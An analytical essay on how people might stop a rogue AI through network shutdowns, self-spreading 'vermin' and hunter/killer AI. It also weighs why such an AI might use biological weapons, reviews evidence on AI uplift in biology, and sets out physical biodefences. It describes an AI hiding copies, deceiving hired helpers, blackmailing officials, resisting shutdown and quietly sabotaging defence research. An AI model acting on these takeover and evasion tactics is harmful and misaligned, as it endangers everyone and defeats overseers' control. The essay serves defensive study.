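Scaling up the Iranian figure by population would put the cost of a global shutdown at about $7 billion a day, which is surely much too low. Many of the countries that would go offline are richer than Iran. Iran also kept a domestic network running, which Ynetnews' *Iran gradually restores internet after record 88-day blackout* describes as carrying local messaging and banking services, and a successful global shutdown would stop those too. The Iranian estimates count lost business and jobs but not deaths from delayed treatment or medicine.

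Exempting essential services from a shutdown would only partly protect them. Iran gave internet access to favoured institutions and sold it to some businesses, but a spokesman for the country's guilds objected that a seller gains nothing from being online if the customers aren't. Similarly, a hospital with a working connection still needs its suppliers and insurers to be online. Each exemption would also leave a connection that the AI might use.

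Iran's experience also gives reason to doubt that a shutdown would stop an AI. The government had unusually tight control over its connections abroad and cut them almost completely, but networks inside the country kept working. A rogue AI with copies in Tehran and Isfahan might have been able to keep coordinating them. Some Iranians tried to get around the block by satellite, while many others didn't dare because they could be arrested, a risk that wouldn't deter an AI.

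### Removing the AI without a network

Even a perfect network shutdown would leave every existing copy of the AI running. Vermeer points out that all three methods would at best contain it, and that people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

Finding and removing a rogue AI during a network shutdown would be very hard. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing the AI's hardware through its network address, but nobody can do that while the network is down. Investigators who discovered how the AI hid itself would need to tell colleagues in other countries, and engineers would need to get cleaning software onto a huge number of machines, using only radio, couriers and whatever telephone lines still worked. Meanwhile, each copy of the AI could carry on with a plan it had stored before the shutdown.

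Officials and analysts ran into this problem in the RAND exercises that Smith and colleagues describe. Participants in one exercise noted that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so they would need a separate system they could trust. In all four exercises, participants doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of computer-controlled machinery such as robots and water systems, and they wanted ways to turn off only the most dangerous equipment. Their preference for selective shutdowns is sensible, if only because it leaves the defenders a network to use, though four two-hour exercises can't establish what would work.

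A broad shutdown makes the most sense early, while the AI is still copying itself and people know roughly where it is. A few hours without network connections might keep it to ten sites instead of ten thousand. Once it has finished spreading, a shutdown still gives defenders time, but it also takes away most of what they need to respond.

### Digital vermin

Vermeer also considers fighting the AI with other software. He has in mind narrow AI systems with little or no freedom to pursue their own goals, which people would release only after a rogue AI had appeared.

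*Digital vermin* would be programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and use up processing time on pointless calculations, leaving less for the AI. Vermeer credits the concept to his RAND colleague Edward Geist and compares it to releasing a pest into an ecosystem that a new species is taking over. The programs would have to get into the machines the AI was using and then change quickly enough to avoid deletion. Vermeer thinks they could probably get in, because the rogue AI's own wide spread would show that the necessary skills existed, although the AI might have secured its machines against newcomers. He is much less sure that the vermin could keep adapting faster than a powerful AI could delete them.

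Ideally, these programs would have an off switch. Vermeer treats the switch as optional because stopping the AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards, and because the AI might find the switch and use it.

Even successful vermin might not achieve much. If the AI works 50 times as fast as a person and the vermin take 90 per cent of its processing time, it would still work five times as fast. The vermin would also slow down other software on the same machines, including software that hospitals and power companies use. Vermin that could distinguish the AI's processes from a hospital's would already have much of what is needed to attack the AI directly.

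WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs that spread around the world in 2017, provide some evidence of how much damage self-spreading software can do. Each was only a few hundred kilobytes and couldn't adapt, yet Dubber and Lazar put the damage at more than $14 billion. Digital vermin would spread in a similar way, and their designers would be trying to make them harder to remove.

### Hunter/killer AI

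A *hunter/killer AI* would spread through networks, find the rogue AI and delete it. It would have to be extremely accurate to be selective. Suppose it examined a billion machines, of which a million held copies of the rogue AI. If it wrongly attacked 0.1 per cent of the clean machines, it would damage about a million of them, as many as were infected. If it missed 1 per cent of the copies, 10,000 would survive, any of which might start spreading again. The rogue AI might also be hard to find. Dubber and Lazar list several data thefts and leaks in which hundreds of gigabytes left large organisations without timely detection, so it could perhaps move around unnoticed too.

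The larger difficulty is that Vermeer's hunter must be able to defeat an adaptable opponent while remaining under human control or having aims that reliably match people's own. He suspects that no system could do both. If developers required a person to approve each deletion, the rogue AI could copy itself again while that person read the request. If they forbade the hunter to rewrite itself, the rogue AI could study the hunter until it found a way to evade it. Without such restrictions, the hunter would have a better chance of winning, but people would have released a second AI that spreads, changes itself and acts without permission. Vermeer discusses adding a separate guardrail AI to keep the hunter in check, but thinks this too might weaken the hunter so much that it lost.

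How bad the trade-off is depends on whether the rogue AI keeps rewriting itself. Antivirus software can recognise a known program without being able to plan, and a hunter program might manage with similarly modest abilities if the AI's files stayed the same. If the AI kept rewriting itself, the hunter program would have to work out what to look for, which takes the kind of general ability that makes a system hard to control.

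Dubber and Lazar give a further reason for caution, although they are writing about weapons that states might build to use on each other. They argue that autonomous, self-copying cyber agents are a credible route to catastrophe because their makers could lose control of them. A hunter/killer AI would fit that description closely. They also note that hacking tools from the US National Security Agency leaked and spread rapidly among criminals. A government that kept a hunter/killer AI in reserve would run the same risk.

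They recommend defences that mostly stay where people put them. These include software that detects unusual behaviour on critical networks, decoy systems that lure parts of the AI into isolated machines, and ways of feeding the AI corrupted data. Such tools couldn't chase a rogue AI around the world, but mistakes would be easier to correct because most of the tools would run on machines the defenders already managed.

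Vermeer worries that restraints would weaken the hunter, but he argues that it might still beat an unrestrained rogue AI by having much more computing power. Governments and companies could give the hunter whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge processing power from scattered machines, often against resistance. Limited bandwidth strengthens his argument, since an AI spread over distant machines can't combine their power as easily as a data centre can.

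Vermeer acknowledges that the reply assumes an AI's capability depends in practice on its computing power. This is plausible for some of the work, such as searching suspicious files. But extra processors wouldn't get the hunter into a private network that refused it access, or reveal a copy of the AI on an unplugged disk. The defenders would also have to be sure they still controlled their data centres. If the rogue AI had secretly taken over some of them, as in the takeover Shulman describes, the defenders might be giving it the extra computing power. Finally, the data centres could help only while connected to the infected machines, so shutting down the internet would remove the advantage.

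### Using the measures together

Vermeer proposes using the measures in layers, since the AI might find a way around any one of them. In his example, people first release software to attack the AI, then shut down the internet to limit the AI's spread and coordination, and keep HEMP as a last resort.

Shutting down the network after releasing hunter programs would interfere with them. They would lose the support of the data centres, and people could no longer order them to stop, though the ability to recall them was the reason people had considered them safe. A partial shutdown might avoid some of these problems. Authorities could cut the links between regions and clear one region at a time while local networks kept working, but only where engineers had prepared the networks to be divided this way.

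Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread around the world, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. He also calls for research into other options. The details of the internet shutdown strongly support his call for planning, because so many of the companies, buildings and cables involved are outside American control. No government could negotiate the necessary consent during an attack.

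Vermeer didn't evaluate any particular method of prevention, so he can't say how likely prevention is to succeed. If it might fail, even an unreliable countermeasure is worth having, as long as using it wouldn't do more harm than the AI would. An early shutdown lasting a few hours could meet that condition. Nobody yet knows enough about hunter/killer AI to say whether that method would.

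## Why an AI might use only biological weapons

A government that cuts off the electricity or the internet to stop an AI also hurts its own people. An AI attacking people would face a similar problem, because it runs on the systems it would be attacking. A nuclear war would burn data centres along with the cities around them, and a blackout would stop many of the AI's processors long before most people ran out of food. Disease can't infect software, and it leaves buildings, power lines and chip factories standing. So an AI that wanted to remove people but keep their machinery intact seems to have good reason to use only biological weapons.

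This reasoning assumes that the AI wants to keep running. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that an AI could want this without being hostile to people. Staying in operation and controlling more resources can help a system achieve many different objectives, so it may pursue both even if it values neither for its own sake. They add that not every capable AI has to behave this way. An AI that didn't care about its own survival would have no reason to spare the power stations.

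### Five kinds of attack

| Means | Harm to people | Harm to the AI's own equipment | Need for human helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Enormous | Very high: blast, fire and electromagnetic pulse | High, unless the AI can take over or deceive the systems that control launches |
| Cyber, against the grid and other services | Severe if the outage lasts | High if the attack is broad, low if the AI can spare its own sites | Low |
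| Chemical | Severe near the release, but victims don't infect others | Low | High, because someone has to make and move large quantities |
| Robotic | Depends on how many robots the AI controls | Low to moderate | High until robots can build and repair one another |
| Biological | Possibly worldwide, because disease spreads by itself | None directly, but severe if the people who maintain the equipment die | High at first, unless robots can do the laboratory work |

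These judgements are rough, but they weaken the case for biological weapons, because chemical and robotic attacks also leave most machinery intact. Even cyberattacks needn't harm the AI much. An AI that controlled the grid's switches could cut power to a hospital while keeping its own data centres running.

Disease differs from other weapons because infected people infect others, so an attacker doesn't have to reach every victim. This matters most to an AI with few machines of its own. Shulman had this kind of AI in mind when he expected attacks that depend more on knowledge than on equipment. An AI with an army of robots could overpower people directly and choose whom to spare.

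Such an army might not take long to assemble. In a paper on robotics, RAND analysts warn that a software update may one day be enough to put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. If people had already bought the robots for factories and homes, the AI would not have to build them.

An AI that used only biological weapons would also give up hacking, which might be its strongest skill and requires no laboratory. It might accept that loss if it hoped people would leave the grid alone as long as it did the same.

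### RAND's study of extinction

Six months before his paper on countermeasures, Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), which examines whether an AI could kill every human through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They didn't consider whether an AI would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. Vermeer explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American) that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

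Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Carbon dioxide wouldn't warm the planet enough to kill everyone, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. An AI would need to get these gases manufactured on an industrial scale without international monitors noticing.

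The team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, though the disease would have to be extremely deadly. One that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. The AI's main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening, because it would have to infect them too or kill them some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out.

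This study is the source of the four conditions for an extinction threat mentioned earlier, such as the ability to run without human maintainers. The team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it met all four. Vermeer finds it plausible that someone will create an AI that meets them, perhaps unintentionally.

The study supports the idea that an AI might use disease, but not the idea that it would use only disease. The study notes that a capable attacker might combine methods. In one of its examples, a disease wouldn't need to stay more than 99 per cent lethal if the attacker also launched nuclear weapons at the places where people survived. By then most of the AI's human opponents would be dead, and it might be willing to sacrifice some equipment to kill the survivors.

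*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) objects that the RAND report gives no reason why an advanced AI would keep to the three methods it covers. This is a fair objection to drawing general reassurance from the report. It is a weaker objection to the report's list of requirements, since an AI that invented a fourth method would still need to keep its electricity running afterwards.

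### The workers an AI would lose

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon expected that once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure on which AI now depends "would almost certainly shut down". Without staff or fuel deliveries, much of the electricity supply could fail within days or weeks. Cooling systems would break down, and small faults would go unrepaired. But the chips would last longer. If an AI had electricity, cooling and 100,000 processors, and 5 per cent of the remaining processors failed every year, it would still have about 60,000 after ten years.

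An AI might therefore attack before it could make its own chips, as long as it had robots to handle power and repairs and expected to build a chip industry in the time left. This requires less than complete independence from people. It is still a huge gamble, because a mistake in planning that industry would be fatal and nobody would be left to help.

Alternatively, the AI could leave enough people alive to do the work, but a disease deadly enough to end human resistance would also kill the workforce. If a disease killed 99.99 per cent of people at random, a power station with 500 staff would have an average of 0.05 survivors, so only about one such station in 20 would have any workers left. If it killed half, about 250 of the staff would survive, but so would about 4 billion other people, including soldiers and engineers who knew where the data centres were.

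Those survivors would help only if the AI could make them comply. They might keep its data centres running because they didn't know it had caused the disease, or because they feared another attack. Neither arrangement looks stable, since investigators might trace the disease to the AI, and frightened workers could sabotage the equipment they maintained. Still, people have obeyed conquerors they hated, so the survivors might obey the AI.

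Using disease alone makes sense for an AI only in a narrow range of cases. An AI with hardly any robots has the most reason to choose a weapon that needs few resources and spreads by itself, but it would be killing the people who keep it running. An AI with a complete robot economy could survive without people, but it could also defeat them in other ways. The argument for using only disease is strongest for an AI with enough machines to maintain itself but too few to win a war.

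### Laboratories and hands

Biological weapons also require physical work before an attack, including experiments that an AI can plan but can't carry out alone. The RAND paper concludes that an AI would need human help or generally capable robots. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks the paper puts too much weight on robots, because an AI could take money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people, or persuade them to help for some other reason.

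Hiring people is easier than building robots to replace them, but anyone the AI hired could make a mistake, ask an awkward question or go to the police. Suppose it needed 20 helpers and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting something suspicious. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the AI deceived them well enough to cut each helper's chance to 1 per cent, the overall chance would fall to about 18 per cent.

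So the AI's skill at deception may matter as much as its knowledge of biology. The calculation also leaves out suppliers and neighbours, who might notice something even if the helpers didn't. A cyberattack would involve far fewer people, which is another reason to doubt that an AI would use only biological weapons.

### Winning without killing

An AI might not need to kill many people to win. The Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND overlooks how conquerors usually win, by showing enough strength to make further resistance look pointless. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered.

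The comparison makes the AI's position look somewhat stronger than it would be. The Dutch were also facing an invading army, and Germany had soldiers and officials to run the country afterwards. An AI that frightened a government into surrender would still need someone to carry out its orders. But the example shows that an attacker can defeat a population without coming close to wiping it out. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it wanted to decide what to do with people.

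Persuasion and money have an advantage over disease because they leave the workforce alive and may even make it helpful. They are also easier to reverse if something goes wrong. An AI that fails to get a friendly politician elected can try again, but after a failed biological attack the whole world would know it was an enemy. An AI that expected its position to improve every year would have good reason to be patient.

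The argument for patience weakens if the AI expects to lose its chance. People might be about to replace it or discover that it had been deceiving them, or a rival AI might be catching up. Under that pressure, it might attack before it could survive without people. Such an attack could be catastrophic even if the AI then destroyed itself, so the fact that it would be irrational offers only a little reassurance.

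### The attack in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes an AI that puts off a coup because people could probably still switch it off. In one of the scenario's two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps using an AI despite warnings that it has its own goals. That AI designs a successor, Agent-5, which by late 2027 could plausibly attempt a coup. Instead it gives officials excellent advice, trades favours and occasionally uses blackmail when it is extremely sure it won't be caught.

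In 2028 the United States and China then set up special economic zones in which AI is the central planner. Human workers move there for the high salaries, and the AI tells them in detail how to build the factories. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. Using disease alone makes sense for an AI that has enough robots to maintain itself but too few to fight. At that rate of production, an AI might not stay in that position for long.

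The biological attack comes only in mid-2030, when an AI called Consensus-1 already controls the world and has spent about three months covering land with factories and solar panels. Once it finds the remaining people too much of an obstacle, it kills most of them with biological weapons and uses drones to kill the few survivors in places such as bunkers and submarines.

The scenario deals with the labour problem by having the robot economy arrive before the attack. This also makes it weak evidence that an AI would rely on disease to win a conflict, because Consensus-1 has already won when it attacks. Even then, it doesn't use only biological weapons.

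Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote *My response to AI 2027* partly to dispute this passage. He doubted that the AI would win so cleanly, and argued that an AI in a powerful position might not attack if it thought there was a high chance of even partial failure. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, an online discussion of the reply, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that a real conflict might look more like a messy war. He said he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep the story short and simple. But he still thought people would be in a grim position against a deceptive superintelligence that already had the government's trust.

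Abram Demski made a more basic objection in the discussion Kokotajlo started. He argued that if a misaligned superintelligence appears, its method of killing people will probably be better than any plan people can think of. Showing that one method might fail therefore proves little.

If people can't predict the methods of a vastly superhuman AI, they can't conclude that stopping disease would be enough to make them safe from it. For the same reason, they can't conclude that it would use only disease.

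A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's article thought that even a superhuman AI would have limited tools. That must be true to some extent, since intelligence alone can't supply electricity or repair a pump. It may be easier to predict what an AI would have to protect than which weapon it would choose. But a very capable AI might manage with simpler chips or less power, so predictions about its needs also become less reliable as its abilities grow.

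### What AI can do in biology now

Nearly all the evidence on AI and biological weapons concerns people who use AI as an assistant. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), reporting on a June 2025 roundtable, warns that general-purpose language models can make biological knowledge and problem-solving available to more people, including malicious ones. It also warns that specialised design tools may let experts do more.

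Researchers disagree about how much language models already help people develop biological weapons. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that existing models can guide motivated users through the process. The best experimental evidence, a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), is less alarming. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with the help of language models from mid-2025. Of those with the models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

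If the two groups were about the same size, those percentages represent four and five people. The trial gives no sign that the models helped novices finish, but with so few successes it can't rule out a modest benefit. No comparable trial seems to have tested models from 2026, which are considerably more capable.

The main evidence about those models comes from their developers. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though the assessment was not flattering.

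Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the signers of a June 2026 open letter that warned of biological weapons derived from AI and called for more safeguards. The letter shows that these executives take the danger seriously, but it isn't evidence of how large the danger is.

Trials of whether models help novices are weak evidence of what an AI could do on its own, whatever the results. The novices do the physical work, in a laboratory that the researchers provide. A rogue AI would have to find a laboratory and a way to get the physical work done, as well as money and a way to avoid detection.

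A failure to help novices also wouldn't show that an autonomous AI was harmless. Novices may fail because written advice can't replace practice, and an AI with money could hire experienced people. Anthropic's finding about well-resourced attackers is more relevant, because a rogue AI with stolen funds would resemble them. But those attackers are people, and unlike a rogue AI, they don't have to hide what they are when they rent a building or meet a supplier.

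A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests from users. This offers much less protection if the model itself has the dangerous goal, since no user has to ask it for anything.

AI might also change what is possible in biology without taking part in an attack. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) claims that even the best scientists can't yet make a pathogen capable of causing extinction, because nobody has the necessary knowledge. If AI produced a century of scientific progress in a decade, that knowledge could arrive by 2036 even if every model refused to work on weapons. One commenter disagreed, guessing that some states have had the ability for decades but no wish to use it, though neither the paper nor the commenter offers measurements.

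An autonomous attack would take much more than biological knowledge. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, but cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. A test of biological skill would measure none of these abilities, so an AI could come much closer to being able to mount an attack without its score changing.

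## Protecting people against an engineered pandemic

If an AI attacked with disease, people could defend themselves by cleaning the air, wearing good respirators and testing sewage for new viruses. None of these defenses hurts people or breaks anything they depend on, which is a serious problem for the claim that humanity can't defend itself without injuring itself.

The most detailed study of such equipment is *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND report by Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025). They considered three very severe outbreaks in the United States: one that spreads extremely fast, one that infects much of the population before anyone has symptoms, and one in which the germ multiplies and persists in the environment. They assumed a nearly worst-case disease and a nearly best-case response by the government and the public. They concluded that physical defences are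 plausible against all three outbreaks, though they describe their analysis as neither precise nor conclusive.

In the fast outbreak, infections double every 3.43 days, an estimate from China's Hubei province just after its first strict lockdowns in 2020. About 16 million Americans do work that keeps vital services running. Starting from one infected worker, half of them are infected after about 23 doublings, on day 79. A vaccine wouldn't be available to everyone until 130 days after detection, even if the government met its ambitious target of developing one in 100 days and supplying it in another 30.

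Equipment has to cover the gap, and it might do so without stopping the outbreak. By the same arithmetic, if infections doubled every 5.7 days, it would take until day 130 for half the workers to be infected. A deliberate attack could start with many infections at once. If 1,000 workers were infected on the first day, half the workforce would be infected by about day 44, and defenders would have to stretch the doubling time to 10 days rather than 5.7.

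### Cleaning the air

Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, filters capture the particles that carry germs, and ultraviolet light inactivates the germs. Engineers compare these methods in equivalent air changes per hour. One equivalent air change removes or inactivates about 63 per cent of the airborne germs in a room within an hour, and three remove or inactivate 95 per cent. Patel and colleagues recommend equipment that provides 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour in every vital workplace. A portable filter that cleans 250 cubic metres of air an hour would achieve this in a room of 100 cubic metres, and typically costs a few hundred dollars.

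Those percentages apply after the infected person has left. While that person is still breathing out germs, the concentration settles at a level that depends on how fast the room loses them. If ventilation, settling and natural decay add up to 2.5 air changes, a machine that adds another 2.5 will halve the concentration. In a stuffy room where they total 1, the same machine will cut it by 71 per cent.

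Halving the concentration of germs in the air doesn't always halve infections. In the standard model, inhaling one infectious dose gives a person a 63 per cent chance of infection. Someone who would have inhaled ten doses during a shift is still more than 99 per cent likely to be infected after inhaling five. Air cleaning also does little to protect two people talking face to face, because the germs reach the listener before they reach the filter.

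Conventional germicidal lamps can injure eyes and skin, so installers aim them above people's heads or enclose them. Newer far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength that penetrates skin much less, so they can shine directly into occupied rooms. They are on sale, but few buildings have them, and the evidence that they inactivate germs in test chambers is much stronger than the evidence that they prevent infections in ordinary buildings. Patel and colleagues also mention vapours such as propylene glycol that could disinfect occupied rooms in a crisis. Installing clean-air technology across a whole country would take years.

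### Reusable respirators

A respirator seals against the face, while an ordinary surgical mask leaks around the edges. American regulators assign half-mask respirators a deliberately cautious protection factor of 10, meaning they assume the wearer breathes in a tenth of the particles in the surrounding air. The average factor in simulated work is between 100 and 1,000, although a poor fit can greatly reduce it.

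Disposable respirators would run out quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* notes that the national stockpile held about 540 million in 2022. If each of the country's 50 million essential workers used one a day, the stockpile would last less than 11 days. A reusable rubber respirator costs $20 to $40 and can last for thousands of shifts. The facepiece can often be stored for ten years and the filters for five.

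Buying a respirator for every essential worker would cost $1–2 billion, a tiny fraction of what a pandemic would cost. The Federation of American Scientists estimates the long-run cost at about $3 per worker per year and urged the administration taking office in 2025 to start stockpiling respirators. The newest models also filter the air the wearer breathes out, so they protect other people when the wearer is infected without knowing it.

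The evidence on masks in everyday life is much less encouraging. *On the misuse of time-dependent models in assessing mask usage* (2026), a sceptical review, cites a 13 per cent reduction in COVID-like illness in a large randomised trial and a 29 per cent reduction (only 3.2 percentage points) in self-reported respiratory symptoms in a 2024 trial. The review concludes that the better trials give little support for a substantial protective effect.

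Those trials asked the public to wear ordinary masks, and many people didn't wear them consistently. The trials are therefore weak evidence of how well tight-fitting respirators would work if employers required them during a lethal epidemic. But they are a good reason not to assume that masks would work as well in everyday use as in a laboratory.

### How the layers combine

The *basic reproduction number*, R0, is the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune or takes precautions. The *effective reproduction number*, R, is the average under current conditions. To find it, multiply R0 by the share of transmission that each layer of protection lets through:

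R = R0 × (share through layer 1) × (share through layer 2) × …

An outbreak shrinks when R, the average number of people each infected person infects, is below 1. Suppose R is 3 without these measures, air cleaning halves transmission, and masks cut it by a further 40 per cent. Then R falls to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A hundred infected people infect 90 others, who infect 81, and the tenth round produces about 35 cases.

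If R0 is 8, the same two layers reduce the average number of people each case infects to 2.4. A hundred cases would then lead to more than 600,000 in the tenth round if there were still enough people to infect. To bring the average below 1, defenders would need another layer that cut transmission by just over 58 per cent, because 1 ÷ 2.4 is about 0.42.

The result is sensitive to the mask figure, as the trial results show.

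| R0 | Cut from air cleaning | Cut from masks | R | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 0.9 | Shrinks |
| 3 | 50% | 29% | 1.07 | Grows slowly |
| 3 | 50% | 13% | 1.31 | Grows |
| 8 | 50% | 40% | 2.4 | Grows fast |

The middle rows are rough because the trials measured illness, not transmission through a whole population. But if masks worked no better than in the trials, the outbreak in the example would grow.

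Multiplying the shares also assumes that the layers are independent, so that each blocks the same proportion of transmission whatever the others do. This is fairly reasonable inside one room. In the model that Patel and colleagues use, the number of germs a worker inhales is proportional to

1 ÷ (Pᵢ × Pₒ × λ)

where Pᵢ is the protection factor of the worker's respirator, Pₒ is the factor by which infected people's respirators reduce what they breathe out, and λ is the rate at which the room loses germs. If both factors are 10 and air cleaning doubles λ, the dose falls by a factor of 10 × 10 × 2 = 200.

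Across a whole society, independence is a much worse assumption. Suppose R0 is 3 and 40 per cent of transmission happens in bars, restaurants and other places where people take off their masks and nobody has cleaned the air. Those places alone give an R of 1.2, so the outbreak grows even if every office and factory is perfectly safe. People who ignore one precaution are likely to ignore the others.

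For the fast outbreak in the RAND study, Patel and colleagues add another layer of protection by assuming that everyone except vital workers avoids all face-to-face contact outside the household. That would be hard on people who live alone, children, and anyone whose job disappears. They also assume that no worker stays at home out of fear. The Federation of American Scientists cites a government projection that absenteeism could reach 40 per cent in an extreme pandemic. If it did, and illness removed another 10 per cent of the workforce, half the posts would be empty.

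### Detection, vaccines and treatments

Early warning is valuable because infections multiply. If they double every 3.43 days, a response that starts a month later has to deal with about 430 times as many.

The usual laboratory test, PCR, copies genetic sequences chosen in advance, so it can't find an unknown germ. Laboratories can find one by sequencing everything in a sample. To detect the silent outbreak, Patel and colleagues propose sequencing 145 billion short fragments of genetic material a day from aircraft waste at ten international airports, and 16 million longer fragments from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers. The numbers are so large because a new virus would contribute only a tiny fraction of the material in the samples. Existing programmes are much smaller. Laboratories could also sequence samples of indoor air, but this method is less developed.

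Detecting a pandemic prevents infections only if people act on the warning. People need respirators within reach, and officials need the authority to respond before many have died.

The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months to go from a published genome to emergency authorisation, so a 100-day vaccine would be roughly three times as fast. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be achievable, since researchers have failed for decades to develop effective vaccines against many pathogens. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, which are among the quickest to redesign for a new virus. Stockpiled drugs may help against known diseases, but they may not work against a new one.

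Vaccine factories need their own staff, as well as workers who supply electricity and make deliveries. Giving all these workers respirators therefore also protects the vaccine supply, and governments can buy respirators before anyone knows what the disease will be.

### Refuges

If a germ persisted in the environment, avoiding infected people wouldn't be enough. Patel and colleagues propose shelters in which fans push filtered air inside, so that air flows out through any leaks, and sealed suits for people who have to leave. They describe an elaborate shelter and one that people could build inside an ordinary house. They mainly recommend building and testing prototypes, so this layer is still far from ready.

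Refuges would also need food, water and medicine for a long stay, and power for the fans. If the AI also cut the electricity, rubber respirators would still work, but refuges without their own power supply would not.

### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027*, from July 2025, combines layers in the same way. He suggests that transmission might fall by a factor of 4 with better air, by a factor of 3 if people are told quickly that they are infected, and by a factor of 1.5 with a simple boost to the immune system. Multiplied together, these give 18, and he estimates an overall reduction of perhaps 10 to 20 times. He argues that this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

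The claim about measles holds only at the upper end of his range. The usual estimate is that each case infects 12 to 18 people where nobody is immune. Dividing that by 20 gives an R below 1, but dividing it by 10 gives 1.2 to 1.8. His three factors are also illustrative guesses, and multiplying them assumes they are independent.

The diseases in AI 2027 spread silently before they kill, and he argues that widespread sequencing would make it very hard for them to spread unnoticed. He concedes that governments today would be slow to install this equipment. But in the scenario, cancer and ageing are cured by 2029, so he thinks it is inconsistent to assume that defences stand still. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

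This is a good objection to the scenario's internal consistency, but it is less reassuring about the real world, where a dangerous AI might arrive before either the filters or a friendly AI to install them. Buterin himself calls a full biological war extremely dangerous, and his argument doesn't cover tiny killer drones or mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules).

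He also sets three conditions for the defences to work. The AI must not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security. It must be unable to hack every other country's defences and disable them at once. And it must not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody bothers to build defences.

Building protection in advance is part of what Buterin calls defensive acceleration. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* notes that OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme explicitly aims to advance defensive acceleration in biology.

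### How the AI might respond

Kokotajlo agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, including biological weapons, if a rival company had a trustworthy AI of similar ability. He doubted that such a rival would exist. The leading company might have absorbed or crushed its competitors, and he feared that even a six-month lead would let the hostile AI find a plan the defenders had missed. Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lead matters much less if installing equipment and taking over both take years.

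An AI could also undermine the defences. Abram Demski pointed out that the best AIs would be developing them in this scenario, and could fail to produce a crucial technology or produce a poor version. Davidson thought a company might detect this by asking human experts for their 50 most promising defences, comparing the list with the AI's, and asking why a good idea was missing. Kokotajlo expected the AI to avoid being caught by funding plenty of impressive projects and neglecting only those that threatened its plans. He thought employees would disagree about whether the gaps were sinister or just reflected priorities, and the suspicious ones wouldn't get enough support to act.

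Equipment is easiest to sabotage before it has been made. If workers fill a warehouse with tested respirators in 2027, an AI that appears in 2029 can't secretly spoil the design. It could interfere with deliveries, but that is harder if the respirators are already in a cupboard at each workplace. Networked sensors are much more exposed because the AI could suppress a warning or flood officials with false ones. This is a strong argument for buying simple equipment early, even where more sophisticated devices would perform better.

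Another commenter described an AI that discouraged people from preparing, then attacked in several ways at once and sent drones after anyone with good protection. Kokotajlo similarly argued that even if France's networks could resist hacking, the country would still have to beat a huge army of robots. Protection against disease can't win that war, but it would force the AI to rely on weapons that use up more of its machines or put its own equipment at risk. The AI would then lose much of the benefit of a selective weapon.

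Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, doubted that people would build defences in time. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the first cases appeared. The way American states handled their respirators gives his pessimism some support. Many bought stocks in 2020 and began discarding them as they expired, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

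### Does attack have the advantage in biology?

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that an engineered pandemic would give attackers an advantage over defenders. He is writing mainly about people who misuse AI. He argues that germs spread by themselves, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people, and that much of the damage will be done before they respond unless they are extremely fast. He supports work on far-UVC, early detection, rapid vaccines and better protective equipment, and thinks future technology might shift the balance. For now, he advises against expecting much from defence and puts more trust in prevention.

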